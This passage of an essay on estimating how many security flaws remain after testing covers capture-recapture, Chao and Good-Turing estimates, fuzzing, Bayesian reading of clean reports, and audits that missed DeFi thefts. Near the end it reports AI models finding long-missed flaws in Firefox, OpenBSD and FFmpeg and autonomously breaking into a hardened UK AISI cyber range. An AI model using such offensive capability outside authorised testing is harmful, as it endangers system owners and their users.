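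Testers who specialise in different things cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one tester looks only for web flaws and finds 20 of a system's 50, and the other looks only for network flaws and finds 20 of its 50, they find none of the same flaws. Chapman's formula then estimates 440 flaws when there are 100.

The system also has to stay the same between searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how a company can use capture-recapture on its own code. A review team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed, then checks how many of them the ordinary testers find again. If developers are changing the code quickly, the estimate may have little value because they add new flaws while the testers are still looking.

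Statisticians have models that relax the assumption of equal difficulty. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, define the four main ones as follows:

| Model | Flaws differ in difficulty | Testers differ in ability |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | No | Yes |
| Mh | Yes | No |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

(Geer's column swaps the meanings of Mt and Mh.)

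In *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (1993), Vander Wiel and Votta of Bell Labs simulated design reviews to see what happens when the assumptions carried over from wildlife studies fail. They recommended grouping faults of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. As Geer notes, this works only if each group is large enough that some of its faults are found by more than one person. A penetration test with a handful of findings will rarely meet that condition.

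Briand and colleagues tested the models on real documents. Software professionals at NASA had separately read specifications with known defects, such as a 17-page description of a cash machine containing 29 defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more readers and compared each team's estimate with the known total. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four readers no model was accurate enough to use. With four or five, Mh worked best when combined with a jackknife, a technique that extrapolates from how much the number of defects found falls when one reader's list is left out. Its median error was between 5% and 16%.

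That is encouraging, but these were short documents with a few dozen defects, and every reader could cover the whole text. For some documents, the "known" defects were those that turned up during later development, so the true totals may have been higher and the underestimates worse.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), a later review, found that most evaluations also recommended Mh with the jackknife. The reviewers called for more practical experience with these methods. Geer's minimum of three penetration tests therefore looks slightly too low, and four or five would be safer.

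### What the ten professionals missed

The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study searched one university network separately, as Geer's proposal requires, although the study wasn't designed to test that proposal. Its appendix lists every finding with a title and scores for severity and difficulty. It doesn't mark which entries describe the same flaw, so anyone counting the overlap between testers has to decide which ones match.

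When findings are matched by title and score, eight flaws appear on more than one list. Seven lists include the TinyPilot without a password, six include the factory password on a Dell iDRAC, four include a factory password on the TinyPilots, and three include a directory server that answered anonymous queries. Another four flaws appear on two lists each: a web page that stored malicious scripts, an outdated Dell management server, TinyPilot accounts with unrestricted administrator rights, and an open remote desktop. Each of the remaining 41 flaws appears on only one list. The totals are 49 flaws and 69 findings.

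Some of these matches are guesses. P9 used vague titles such as "Insecure Authentication Supported", which, judging by the scores, probably refers to the TinyPilot password. Lin and colleagues say that eight people, not seven, found the main TinyPilot flaw. P7 may be the eighth, but moving P7's entry there would not change the number of flaws with one or two finders.

Chapman's formula gives very different answers depending on the pair of testers:

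| Pair | Findings | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P4 | 13 and 13 | 0 | 195 |
| P1 and P2 | 13 and 8 | 1 | 62 |
| P2 and P5 | 8 and 7 | 3 | 17 |
| P6 and P7 | 3 and 3 | 2 | 4 |

Of the 45 possible pairs of testers, 37 give an estimate below 49, the number of flaws that the group as a whole had already found. One reason is that testers tend to find the same easy flaws. P2 and P5 both found the TinyPilot and the iDRAC, as most people did, and this overlap made it look as if few flaws were left to find. Another reason is that some testers found very few flaws. Two testers with three findings each can't produce an estimate above 15, even if their findings don't overlap and the network has thousands of flaws.

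With ten testers, it is possible to ignore the easy flaws and look only at the rare ones. Let $S$ be the number of known flaws, $f_1$ the number with exactly one finder, and $f_2$ the number with exactly two. The biostatistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Chao's estimate can be derived by supposing that each rare flaw has $\lambda$ finders on average. If finders turn up independently, the numbers of flaws with zero, one and two finders are in the ratio $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$ (the Poisson distribution). The number with no finders, $f_0$, is then $f_1/\lambda$, and since $f_1/f_2 = 2/\lambda$, $f_0 = f_1^2/(2f_2)$. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the expected number with no finders can only be larger than this, so statisticians treat the estimate as a lower bound.

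A related formula, Good-Turing, estimates the chance that the next finding will be new as $f_1/n$, where $n$ is the number of findings so far. The intuition is that any finding, if it had arrived last, would have been new only if nobody else had made it, and $f_1/n$ is the share of findings like that.

The table shows the results of both formulas for the network under three ways of matching the entries. The second separates P1's directory-server entry from the others, because Lin and colleagues rated it far less severe, and matches P3's "Directory listing" to P9's "Directory Traversal". The third is a simplification in which eight people found the TinyPilot flaw, six found the iDRAC flaw, and every other flaw had one or two finders. The last column extrapolates to a larger sample using a standard formula.

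| Matching | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Chao's estimate | Chance the next finding is new | New flaws from ten more testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By title and score | 41 | 4 | 259 | 59% | 37 |
| Two decisions changed | 40 | 6 | 182 | 58% | 34 |
| Simplified | 39 | 8 | 144 | 57% | 31 |

The estimated total is unreliable. It nearly doubles from the bottom row to the top row because $f_2$, which is in the denominator, is tiny. Even if the top row's matching is right, the usual 95% interval runs from about 120 to 670. The simplest form of the jackknife gives only 86. These totals suggest at most that the ten testers probably missed more flaws than they found, and the jackknife total is slightly too low to support even that.

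The short-range predictions hardly depend on the matching. In every version, more than half of the next tester's findings would be new, and ten more testers would find another 31 to 37 flaws. These predictions are also more useful to a client deciding whether to pay for another test.

The AI agents' findings allow a rough check of this estimate. Judging by their titles, about ten of the 15 valid findings (67%) from the two versions of ARTEMIS were flaws that no professional had listed, a little above the predicted 59%. The agents had different strengths from the professionals, so the close match may be partly luck.

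These estimates could also be too high. If P1 and P4 have different habits, as their lists suggest, their findings overlap less than those of interchangeable testers would on the same flaws. Patching during the test may also have reduced the overlap. Chao's estimate is a lower bound only if neither effect is large.

### Fuzzing as a search for new species

Ten testers are a small sample, but a fuzzer can try millions of inputs a day. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a forest and the program's response as the animal's species. The response might be the path the input takes through the code and whether the program crashes. Ecologists have spent decades estimating how many species they have yet to see, and fuzzing teams can use their formulas.

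Böhme ran a well-known fuzzer, AFL, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Exactly one input had reached each of 447 paths, and exactly two inputs had reached each of another 70. The Good-Turing estimate was $447/63{,}600{,}000$, or about one new path for every 142,000 inputs, and Chao's formula implied that AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach. Twelve hours later, only 95 paths had a single input, and the estimates had changed to about one new path for every 1.3 million inputs and 98% of reachable paths found.

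AFL's own display was much less informative. It showed the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second. Someone relying on that number could have stopped too early or continued unnecessarily.

By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The estimate had been about 6,370 after 12 hours, nearly 1,000 higher, and about 5,200 after 24 hours, which was less than AFL went on to find. Both earlier estimates were useful guides to whether the fuzzer was close to finished, but Chao's formula was not a strict lower bound here.

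When a fuzzer has found no crashes, the Good-Turing estimate still gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause one. A first crash would count as a new species, so the next input can't be more likely to cause a crash than to show a new species. After 24 hours of fuzzing, that bound was about one in 1.3 million.

This limits the chance of a crash per input, not the chance that the program has a flaw. AFL was trying more than 1,400 inputs a second, so an event with a one-in-1.3-million chance would happen about every 15 minutes. In theory, a crash could be nearly that common, and an attacker with the same fuzzer would probably find it in an afternoon. A client who wants protection against an attacker with a month to search needs a much lower limit.

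The estimate also covers only flaws that the fuzzer can trigger and recognise. In a companion paper, *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme gives the example of a flaw in an Android app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never trigger it. A fuzzer might also produce an input that gives an ordinary user administrator rights, but fail to recognise the flaw because nothing crashes.

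Böhme met representatives of a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or what remaining risk was acceptable, and the company said it mostly relied on experience. A threshold based on the Good-Turing estimate would be an improvement, as long as the certificate stated which fuzzer and which kinds of failure it covered.

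A more technical problem is that the formulas assume every input comes from the same distribution. AFL violates this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and makes variations on it, so a single input can lead to others that reach a whole new region of the program. Ten minutes into the test of libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolation for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Later forecasts were mostly within a percentage point, probably because few such regions remained.

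Human testers adapt too. A tester who steals one password may be able to reach ten more flaws, and overlap between reports from testers who never got that password does not indicate that those ten exist.

### Whether there is a total to estimate

All these methods assume that two people can agree on whether they found the same flaw. Counting P4's three entries for outdated iDRAC software as one flaw, for example, would lower Chao's estimate for the network from 259 to 237.

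Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, raises the deeper objection that the supply of undiscovered flaws is essentially unlimited. Spring starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Whether a program can reach an insecure state is such a question, so no general procedure can produce a complete list of vulnerabilities. Spring adds that any program connected to a network can receive endless input, and that no realistic search could cover the states of even a modest isolated system.

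What counts as a flaw also depends on the owner's security policy, which can change. Spring's example is a DNS server, which looks up internet addresses. Answering queries from anyone may be the server's purpose or a vulnerability, depending on who runs it. Spring concludes that organisations should concentrate on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, while still using good engineering to reduce the number of flaws.

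The theorems are sound, but they only rule out a single method that works for all programs. They don't show that any particular program has an unlimited number of flaws. People can still prove things about individual programs, and a very simple one may have no flaws at all. Spring's practical advice makes sense whenever there are far more flaws than anyone can fix, even if their number is limited.

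In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) built a program with an infinite number of vulnerabilities. Its 622 lines of code start with 11 flaws. Each time the program runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more, so after $k$ runs there are $11 + 5k$. Developers could fix each module independently, and each flaw could have its own entry under the rules of CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

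This depends heavily on how flaws are counted. Correcting the template would stop the program from producing more flaws, and a developer who counts causes instead of components would find at most 16. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate this objection and reply that CVE counts by component. They also concede that their proof doesn't show that the number is infinite in other programs, and that it may be possible to find and fix every flaw in a particular well-engineered program.

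A total for "all vulnerabilities" in a large system may not mean much, but a narrower total can. The number of machines on the university network that accepted a factory password was between zero and about 8,000, and a program could test every one. The number of paths that AFL can reach in libjpeg-turbo is also finite, and a week of fuzzing found nearly all of them. A tester can therefore defend an estimate for one class of flaw and one search method, given a stated rule for what counts as one flaw.

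Some of the estimates would remain valid even if the number of flaws were unlimited. Good-Turing requires no assumption about the total, and a lower bound of 144 flaws is still correct if the true number is infinite.

These methods all require some findings, however. If two testers both find nothing, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of zero flaws, no matter how long they searched.

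## How far a clean report should change belief

When testers find nothing, a client can estimate how likely the testers were to find a flaw if there was one. The client can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, to update their belief about the system.

### One flaw and one tester

Suppose a system may contain one serious flaw. Before the test, the client gives the flaw a probability $p$ of being there. If it is there, the tester finds it with probability $d$. Assume the tester never raises a false alarm.

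A clean report can then come about in two ways. The flaw may be there and the tester misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or there may be no flaw, which has probability $1-p$. The client's new belief in the flaw is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

For a client who starts out 80% sure that the flaw is there, the results are:

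| Detection probability $d$ | Belief in the flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 29% |

A clean report from a weak tester should barely change the client's belief that the system has a flaw. Even if the tester finds the flaw nine times out of ten when it exists, the client should put the chance that it is there at more than one in four after a clean report.

The same result is easier to use as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean report if the system has the flaw, divided by its probability if the system doesn't. Here the ratio is $(1-d)/1 = 1-d$. A client who is 80% sure the flaw is there starts with odds of 4 to 1 and multiplies them by this ratio. With $d = 0.5$, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%.

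The ratio doesn't depend on $p$, so people who disagree about the system can still agree about the strength of the evidence. With $d = 0.5$, someone who starts at 10% ends at about 5%. Schell, whose tiger teams found serious weaknesses in every system they evaluated, might reasonably have started at 99%. A clean report with $d = 0.9$ would have lowered that to 91%.

The value of $d$ depends on the flaw as well as the tester. On the university network, eight of the ten professionals found the TinyPilot that had no password, but the average tester found only 14% of the known flaws. If a client starts out 80% sure that a flaw exists, a clean report from one such tester would lower that to 44% for a flaw as easy to find as the TinyPilot's, but only to 77% for a typical flaw.

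A clean report is also better evidence that a system doesn't have many flaws than that it has none. If a system has ten flaws and a tester has an independent 20% chance of finding each, the tester misses all ten only about 11% of the time. The client can then be fairly confident that the system doesn't have many such flaws, but it may still have one, which may be enough for an attacker.

### Several clean reports

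If testers miss flaws independently, the client can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two testers with $d = 0.5$ both miss a flaw a quarter of the time, so two clean reports reduce 4-to-1 odds that a flaw exists to even odds, or 50%.

But suppose that neither tester can recognise half of all flaws, and that both always find the rest. Each tester still has $d = 0.5$, but they miss the same flaws, so the chance that both miss a flaw is also 50%. The first clean report lowers the client's belief from 80% to 67%, but the second doesn't change it, and neither would twenty more from testers with the same blind spot.

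Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved a general version of this. Let $\theta_i$ be the chance that a method misses flaw $i$, and let $E$ stand for an average over all the flaws a program might have. If two people separately apply the same method, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

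The first term on the right is the probability that both testers miss a flaw if their misses are independent. The variance measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if they are all equally hard to find. In practice, then, two people using the same method are more likely to miss the same flaw than independence predicts. In the blind-spot example, $\theta$ is 0 for half the flaws and 1 for the other half, so the variance is 0.25 and the total is 0.5, compared with 0.25 under independence.

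For two different methods, A and B, the chance that both miss is

$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two methods together find more flaws than independence predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which computer science students looked for 16 planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. The data cover 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested what the programs did. On average, the code readers missed a fault 43% of the time and the testers 48%, but the two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the code readers missed.

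The table shows the chance that everyone in a group misses a randomly chosen fault. The first three rows are the researchers' own estimates, and the others extend the same calculation to ten people. The last column assumes a client who starts out 80% sure that the program contains one such fault.

| Group | Chance that all miss | Belief after all report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two functional testers | 30.6% | 55% |
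| Two code readers | 24.4% | 49% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 43% |
| Ten functional testers | 7.6% | 23% |
| Ten code readers | 2.4% | 9% |
| Five of each | 0.13% | 0.5% |

If the ten functional testers missed faults independently, all ten would miss a given fault about 0.07% of the time, roughly a hundredth of the figure in the table. Most of the difference comes from two faults that more than 90% of the functional testers missed. With so few faults, the figures for groups of ten are rough. The benefit of mixing also varied between the two programs. In one, the covariance was slightly positive, though one person of each kind still did better than two of the same kind.

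Testers who took the same courses and run the same scanner probably resemble the ten functional testers. A second clean report from such testers should count for less than the first, and a tenth for very little. A client who has already paid for one such test would usually learn more from a tester with a different background, even if that tester is slightly weaker. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) similarly points out that the best pair of intrusion detection programs may not be the two that perform best alone, because those two may miss the same attacks.

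### A tester of unknown quality

Clients rarely know $d$, and glowing reviews like those of the freelancers who attacked the login form do not reveal it.

Suppose a client thinks a tester is equally likely to be strong, with $d = 0.9$, or weak, with $d = 0.1$. The client is again 80% sure that the system has a serious flaw. Out of 1,000 tests like this one, the expected numbers are:

| | Flaw present, tester misses it | No flaw | All clean reports |
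|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tests by weak testers | 360 | 100 | 460 |
| 500 tests by strong testers | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The flaw is present in 400 of the 600 cases with a clean report, or 67%. The probability would be the same for a tester whose $d$ is known to be 0.5, so only the average $d$ matters for a single report. The clean report also raises the probability that this tester is weak from 50% to 77%, because weak testers wrote 460 of the 600 clean reports.

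If the client rehires the same tester, who makes a fresh attempt and again finds nothing, belief in the flaw falls only from 67% to 62%. If the client instead hires a new tester from the same pool, whose misses are independent of the first tester's, a second clean report lowers the belief to 50%. After ten clean reports from the original tester, the client should still be 41% sure the flaw is there. For a tester whose $d$ was known to be 0.5 and whose ten attempts were independent, the figure would be 0.4%.

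A clean report should make a client doubt the tester mainly when the client had good reason to expect findings. If the client had started out only 10% sure that there was a flaw, the same clean report would have raised the probability of a weak tester from 50% to just 52%.

### The rule of three

Some tests consist of many similar trials, such as thousands of requests to a website. If each trial independently fails with probability $x$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-x)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $x$:

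$$(1-x)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had seen no cases of a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without the complication, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

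The "95%" in this bound means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean run of $n$ trials would happen less than 5% of the time. Turning this into a probability that the rate is low requires a prior belief, as before. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rate is below $3/n$ after a clean run is also about 95%.

Other ways of expressing ignorance give different answers. After 100 clean trials, the prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should instead use what they know about the rate, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". This seems right for security tests too. If a client knows that a developer's last three systems all had serious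 flaws, they should take that into account when judging the fourth.

Software engineers developed similar methods for programs that had passed every test. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) derived formulas that estimate a program's probability of failure by combining random test results with prior beliefs and information about which inputs the program will receive. An engineer can adjust the estimate if the expected inputs change.

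Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a perfect record can prove about very rare failures. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer started with no idea of its failure rate, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If a program has run without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge of it should give it an even chance of running without failure for as long again. Standards for civil aircraft called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To give a program an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run perfectly for that long, or about 114,000 years.

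Observers with strong prior beliefs need less testing, but most of their confidence comes from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe this before they start testing. A developer's record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced nine successful products out of nine, and the engineers knew nothing about it beforehand, they should still expect about a 9% chance of failure on the next one.

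A long run of clean results can eventually reduce the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered a safety system for a nuclear power station that should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. They imagined an assessor who thought there was a 5% chance that the test results were positively correlated, so that one success made the next more likely. They calculated the lowest confidence in the system compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero.

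In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) found that in some scenarios a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This happens because even an acceptable system should fail eventually. One that fails once in 20,000 demands would almost certainly fail during a million tests. If it doesn't, the tests may have been too easy, or the people checking the results may have missed failures.

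Salako and Zhao's calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and I don't think most clients should become less confident each time a good tester finds nothing. The fall in confidence depends partly on the assessor assuming that the software has at least one fault. When Salako and Zhao allowed for fault-free software, their preliminary results came much closer to those of an ordinary analysis that treats the tests as independent.

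### Attackers choose their inputs

The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose testers copy 3,000 requests at random from a website's ordinary traffic, and none causes a security failure. The rule puts the failure rate for ordinary traffic below one in 1,000.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 goes to the password-reset page, and that this page lets anyone take over any account. The sample has a 74% chance of including no request to that page. The bound would still be correct, since only one ordinary request in 10,000 goes wrong, but an attacker can go straight to the reset page and succeed at the first attempt.

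For the same reason, Miller and colleagues' adjustment for new inputs can't make the bound hold. It works when an engineer can describe the new mix of inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs the engineer left out. Attackers also learn from each other. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2004 that once somebody discovers a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it.

Another way to calculate the bound is to count attackers instead of inputs. If ten people, drawn at random from all the likely attackers, each spend a week on a system and fail, the exact version of the bound is 26%, so up to about a quarter of such attackers could still succeed in a week. This method allows attackers to choose their own inputs, but clients can't draw a random sample of attackers, and the testers they hire may have different skills and less time than real attackers.

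The owner also has to consider how many people will try. If each of 100 attackers independently has a 2% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Showing that the rate is as low as 2% would take about 150 failed attackers, far more than almost any client could afford. Automated attacks on AI models make large samples much cheaper, and a later section covers the bounds researchers have derived for them.

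### Whether a test can count in favour of security

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come later. For example, Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it.

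Herley is mainly concerned with advice that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting such advice would require a system known to be secure without the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Organisations can find reasons to add measures when new attacks appear, but no observation can give them a reason to drop one, so useless measures pile up.

Weaker claims, such as that a measure "improves" security, can be just as hard to refute. Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than those on ships without them, unless a ship sinks. Similarly, someone defending a security measure can explain away any lack of visible benefit by saying the right attack hasn't come yet.

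The argument also applies to penetration tests. After five clean reports, a consultant can always say that a sixth test would have found something, and the client cannot prove the consultant wrong.

But a clean report can be useful without being proof. With $d = 0.9$, it cuts the odds of a flaw to a tenth of what they were. Each further clean report from a good tester makes the consultant's claim less likely, though never impossible, as long as the testers' misses are independent.

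Herley's argument is compatible with this reply. It covers claims with no time limit, and Herley suggests making a claim testable by stating the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. No test could refute the claim that somebody will one day break into the clinic's booking system, but the clinic can test whether a competent web tester would break in within ten days. Herley also accepts that probabilities are very useful in practice if analysts assume realistic limits on what attackers know and can afford.

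Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2004, against the view of some security specialists, that probability applies to attacks even though attackers act on purpose. The uncertainty belongs to the system's owner, who doesn't know when the next attack will come or whether it will succeed. They admit that the probabilities are hard to estimate, and that past data are almost useless for one-off attacks by hostile governments. But people who call a system "sufficiently secure" are already making a judgement about these probabilities, and writing the numbers down lets others challenge them.

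*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to propose that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do. For example, a developer might claim that no patient can open another patient's record. If a tester finds a way to do it, the developer has to fix the system or narrow the claim. The claim deserves more confidence if a tester who was likely to find a way fails to do so.

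Herley's argument remains strongest for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. No tester looks for them, so $d$ is close to 0, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even a hundred clean reports would barely change the odds. A client who worries about such attacks needs other evidence, such as how much code an attacker can reach and how much damage a successful attack could do.

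## Clean results that later searches overturned

Blockchain finance has an unusually open record of clean results that later proved wrong. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it and can hold money. Decentralised finance (DeFi) services, called protocols, use smart contracts to lend money or exchange currencies without a bank. Security firms publish many of their audits of this code, and anyone can see a theft on the ledger.

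These audits usually list flaws, which the developers fix before the firm issues its final report. A clean result means the auditors found no other serious flaws. If an attacker later breaks in, the auditors may have missed the flaw or never looked at that code, as with any clean report. But the developers may also have added the flaw after the audit, in which case the clean result was correct when the auditors wrote it.

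### Euler Finance

Euler, a lending protocol, launched in December 2021 and lost about $197 million to an attacker in March 2023. Euler's *Audits* lists reviews by Halborn, Certora and Sherlock, and a joint audit by Solidified and ZK Labs. The joint audit, which Euler announced in 2021, had found no critical or major bugs. Euler also offered up to $1 million for reports of critical flaws.

In 2022, an outside researcher known as Kankodu reported a smaller bug that every auditor had missed. It let an attacker steal the first deposit in a new lending market. Euler paid $50,000 for the report, according to The Block's *Whitehat claims a bug fix inadvertently led to the $200M Euler attack*. To fix the bug in existing markets, Euler's developers added a function that let users donate their assets to the protocol's reserves.

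The new function didn't check whether donors could still cover their debts. When a borrower's collateral no longer covers a loan, a lending protocol lets someone else take over the position and pays them a bonus. The attacker deliberately donated enough collateral to become insolvent, then liquidated their own position for a bonus larger than the donation.

One firm had audited the fix before it went live in July 2022. Euler's account identifies the firm only as the protocol's insurer, which had its own money at stake. It was evidently Sherlock, which agreed to pay Euler $4.5 million for "a missed vulnerability", according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). Another auditor, Omniscia, said it had reviewed only Euler's connection to the data service Chainlink.

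Most of the firms on Euler's list had examined the program before it changed, so their reviews were irrelevant to the theft. Sherlock reviewed the new function but missed the flaw, and nobody claimed the bounty for it during the next eight months or so. The smaller bug is a clearer case of a new tester finding what others had missed, because Kankodu found it in code that the auditors had already reviewed.

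### Balancer

Balancer, an exchange protocol, had even more audits. Brave New Coin counts more than ten between 2021 and 2023, and CryptoSlate's *How 11 audits couldn’t stop Balancer’s $128 million hack redefining DeFi risks* counts 11. On 3 November 2025, attackers stole more than $100 million from its pools, which hold several currencies that users can swap for one another.

The flaw was a rounding error. Before pricing a swap, the program multiplied the amount the user wanted by an exchange rate and dropped any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give the example of 17 of a currency's smallest units at a rate of about 1.058. The exact result is 17.99, but the program used 17, undervaluing the withdrawal by about 5%. An ordinary swap involves far more units, so the lost fraction is negligible. The attackers first swapped away most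 of a pool's balance, then repeated tiny swaps until the errors added up to a large sum.

Three of the four audit firms later explained what they had reviewed. The table combines the account by Brener and colleagues with Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025).

| Date | Firm | Code reviewed | Relation to the flaw |
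|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Early pools and the central vault | Rounding present, but harmless in these pools |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version of Balancer v2 | Flaw absent, but similar rounding errors found |
| August to September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to the stable pools | Developers added vulnerable pools during and just after the audit, outside its scope |
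| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pools | Rounding problem reported, severity "undetermined" |
| June to September 2022 | Certora | Stable pools, including the type later robbed | In scope, but missed |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | The type of pool later robbed | Mathematical library out of scope |

Reviewers had nearly caught the flaw. At the time of OpenZeppelin's first audit, a comment in the code said the rounding was safe unless a developer changed how another function worked. Balancer's developers later made that change. Trail of Bits then reported the problem in October 2021, but its reviewers could not tell whether it was exploitable in the pools they examined.

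Certora's review failed for a different reason. The firm used formal verification, in which software tries to prove mathematically that a program obeys stated rules for every possible input. It proved, for example, that nobody could create new shares in a pool without adding assets. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) called the contracts "correct with respect to the formal rules". But no rule required that swapping one currency for another and back never make a profit. Certora now says such a rule would have caught the flaw. Two of its researchers had also reviewed the code by hand.

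The firms wrote these accounts after a costly failure and had good reason to blame the scope. Certora's account is more credible because Certora admits that the code was in scope. Trail of Bits' explanation for its 2022 review is less complete. That review left out the mathematical library, but Certora and OpenZeppelin both trace the error to a scaling step that runs before the pool's main calculation, so the omission may not fully explain the miss.

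Counting ten clean audits as ten independent pieces of evidence would have led to a serious overestimate of Balancer's security. Several of the audits examined code without the rounding flaw, and one had reported it. According to Trail of Bits, the industry did not see rounding as a major risk in 2021, but by 2023 attackers were using it to drain other protocols. Rereading the 2021 finding then would have cost far less than another audit.

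### Firefox, OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In early 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Mozilla's Firefox browser for security flaws. Fuzzers, staff and bounty hunters had already tested the browser for years. Anthropic submitted 112 reports in about two weeks. Mozilla confirmed 22 security flaws, and the other 90 reports mostly described ordinary bugs.

The second batch was much larger. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 flaws that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. The stronger model and any extra effort put into the second search are more likely to explain most of the increase than a few weeks of changes to Firefox. Because the second search found more flaws than the first, Geer's removal method can't estimate how many remain.

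Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but everyone whose reports they analysed missed it, as did everyone who searched the system over the next two decades.

The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. A test can run a line of code millions of times without supplying the unusual values that make it fail. Records of which code the tests ran are therefore more useful for finding untested code than for showing that the rest was tested thoroughly.

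Anyone could have read the flawed code in OpenBSD and FFmpeg before the flaws were found. The later searches used a different tester and a partly different method, since a language model, unlike a fuzzer, can read code and reason about it. A skilled human reviewer might have found the flaws with enough time, but few organisations would pay someone to reread decades-old code that already has a good reputation.

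### The UK institute's simulated network

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar reversal in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised this one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

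Many practice networks contain a deliberate route for the attacker to find. AISI had hardened this one without planning any way in, and both models did original security research to break it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures gave some indication of how hard the network was to attack, but it was not secure.

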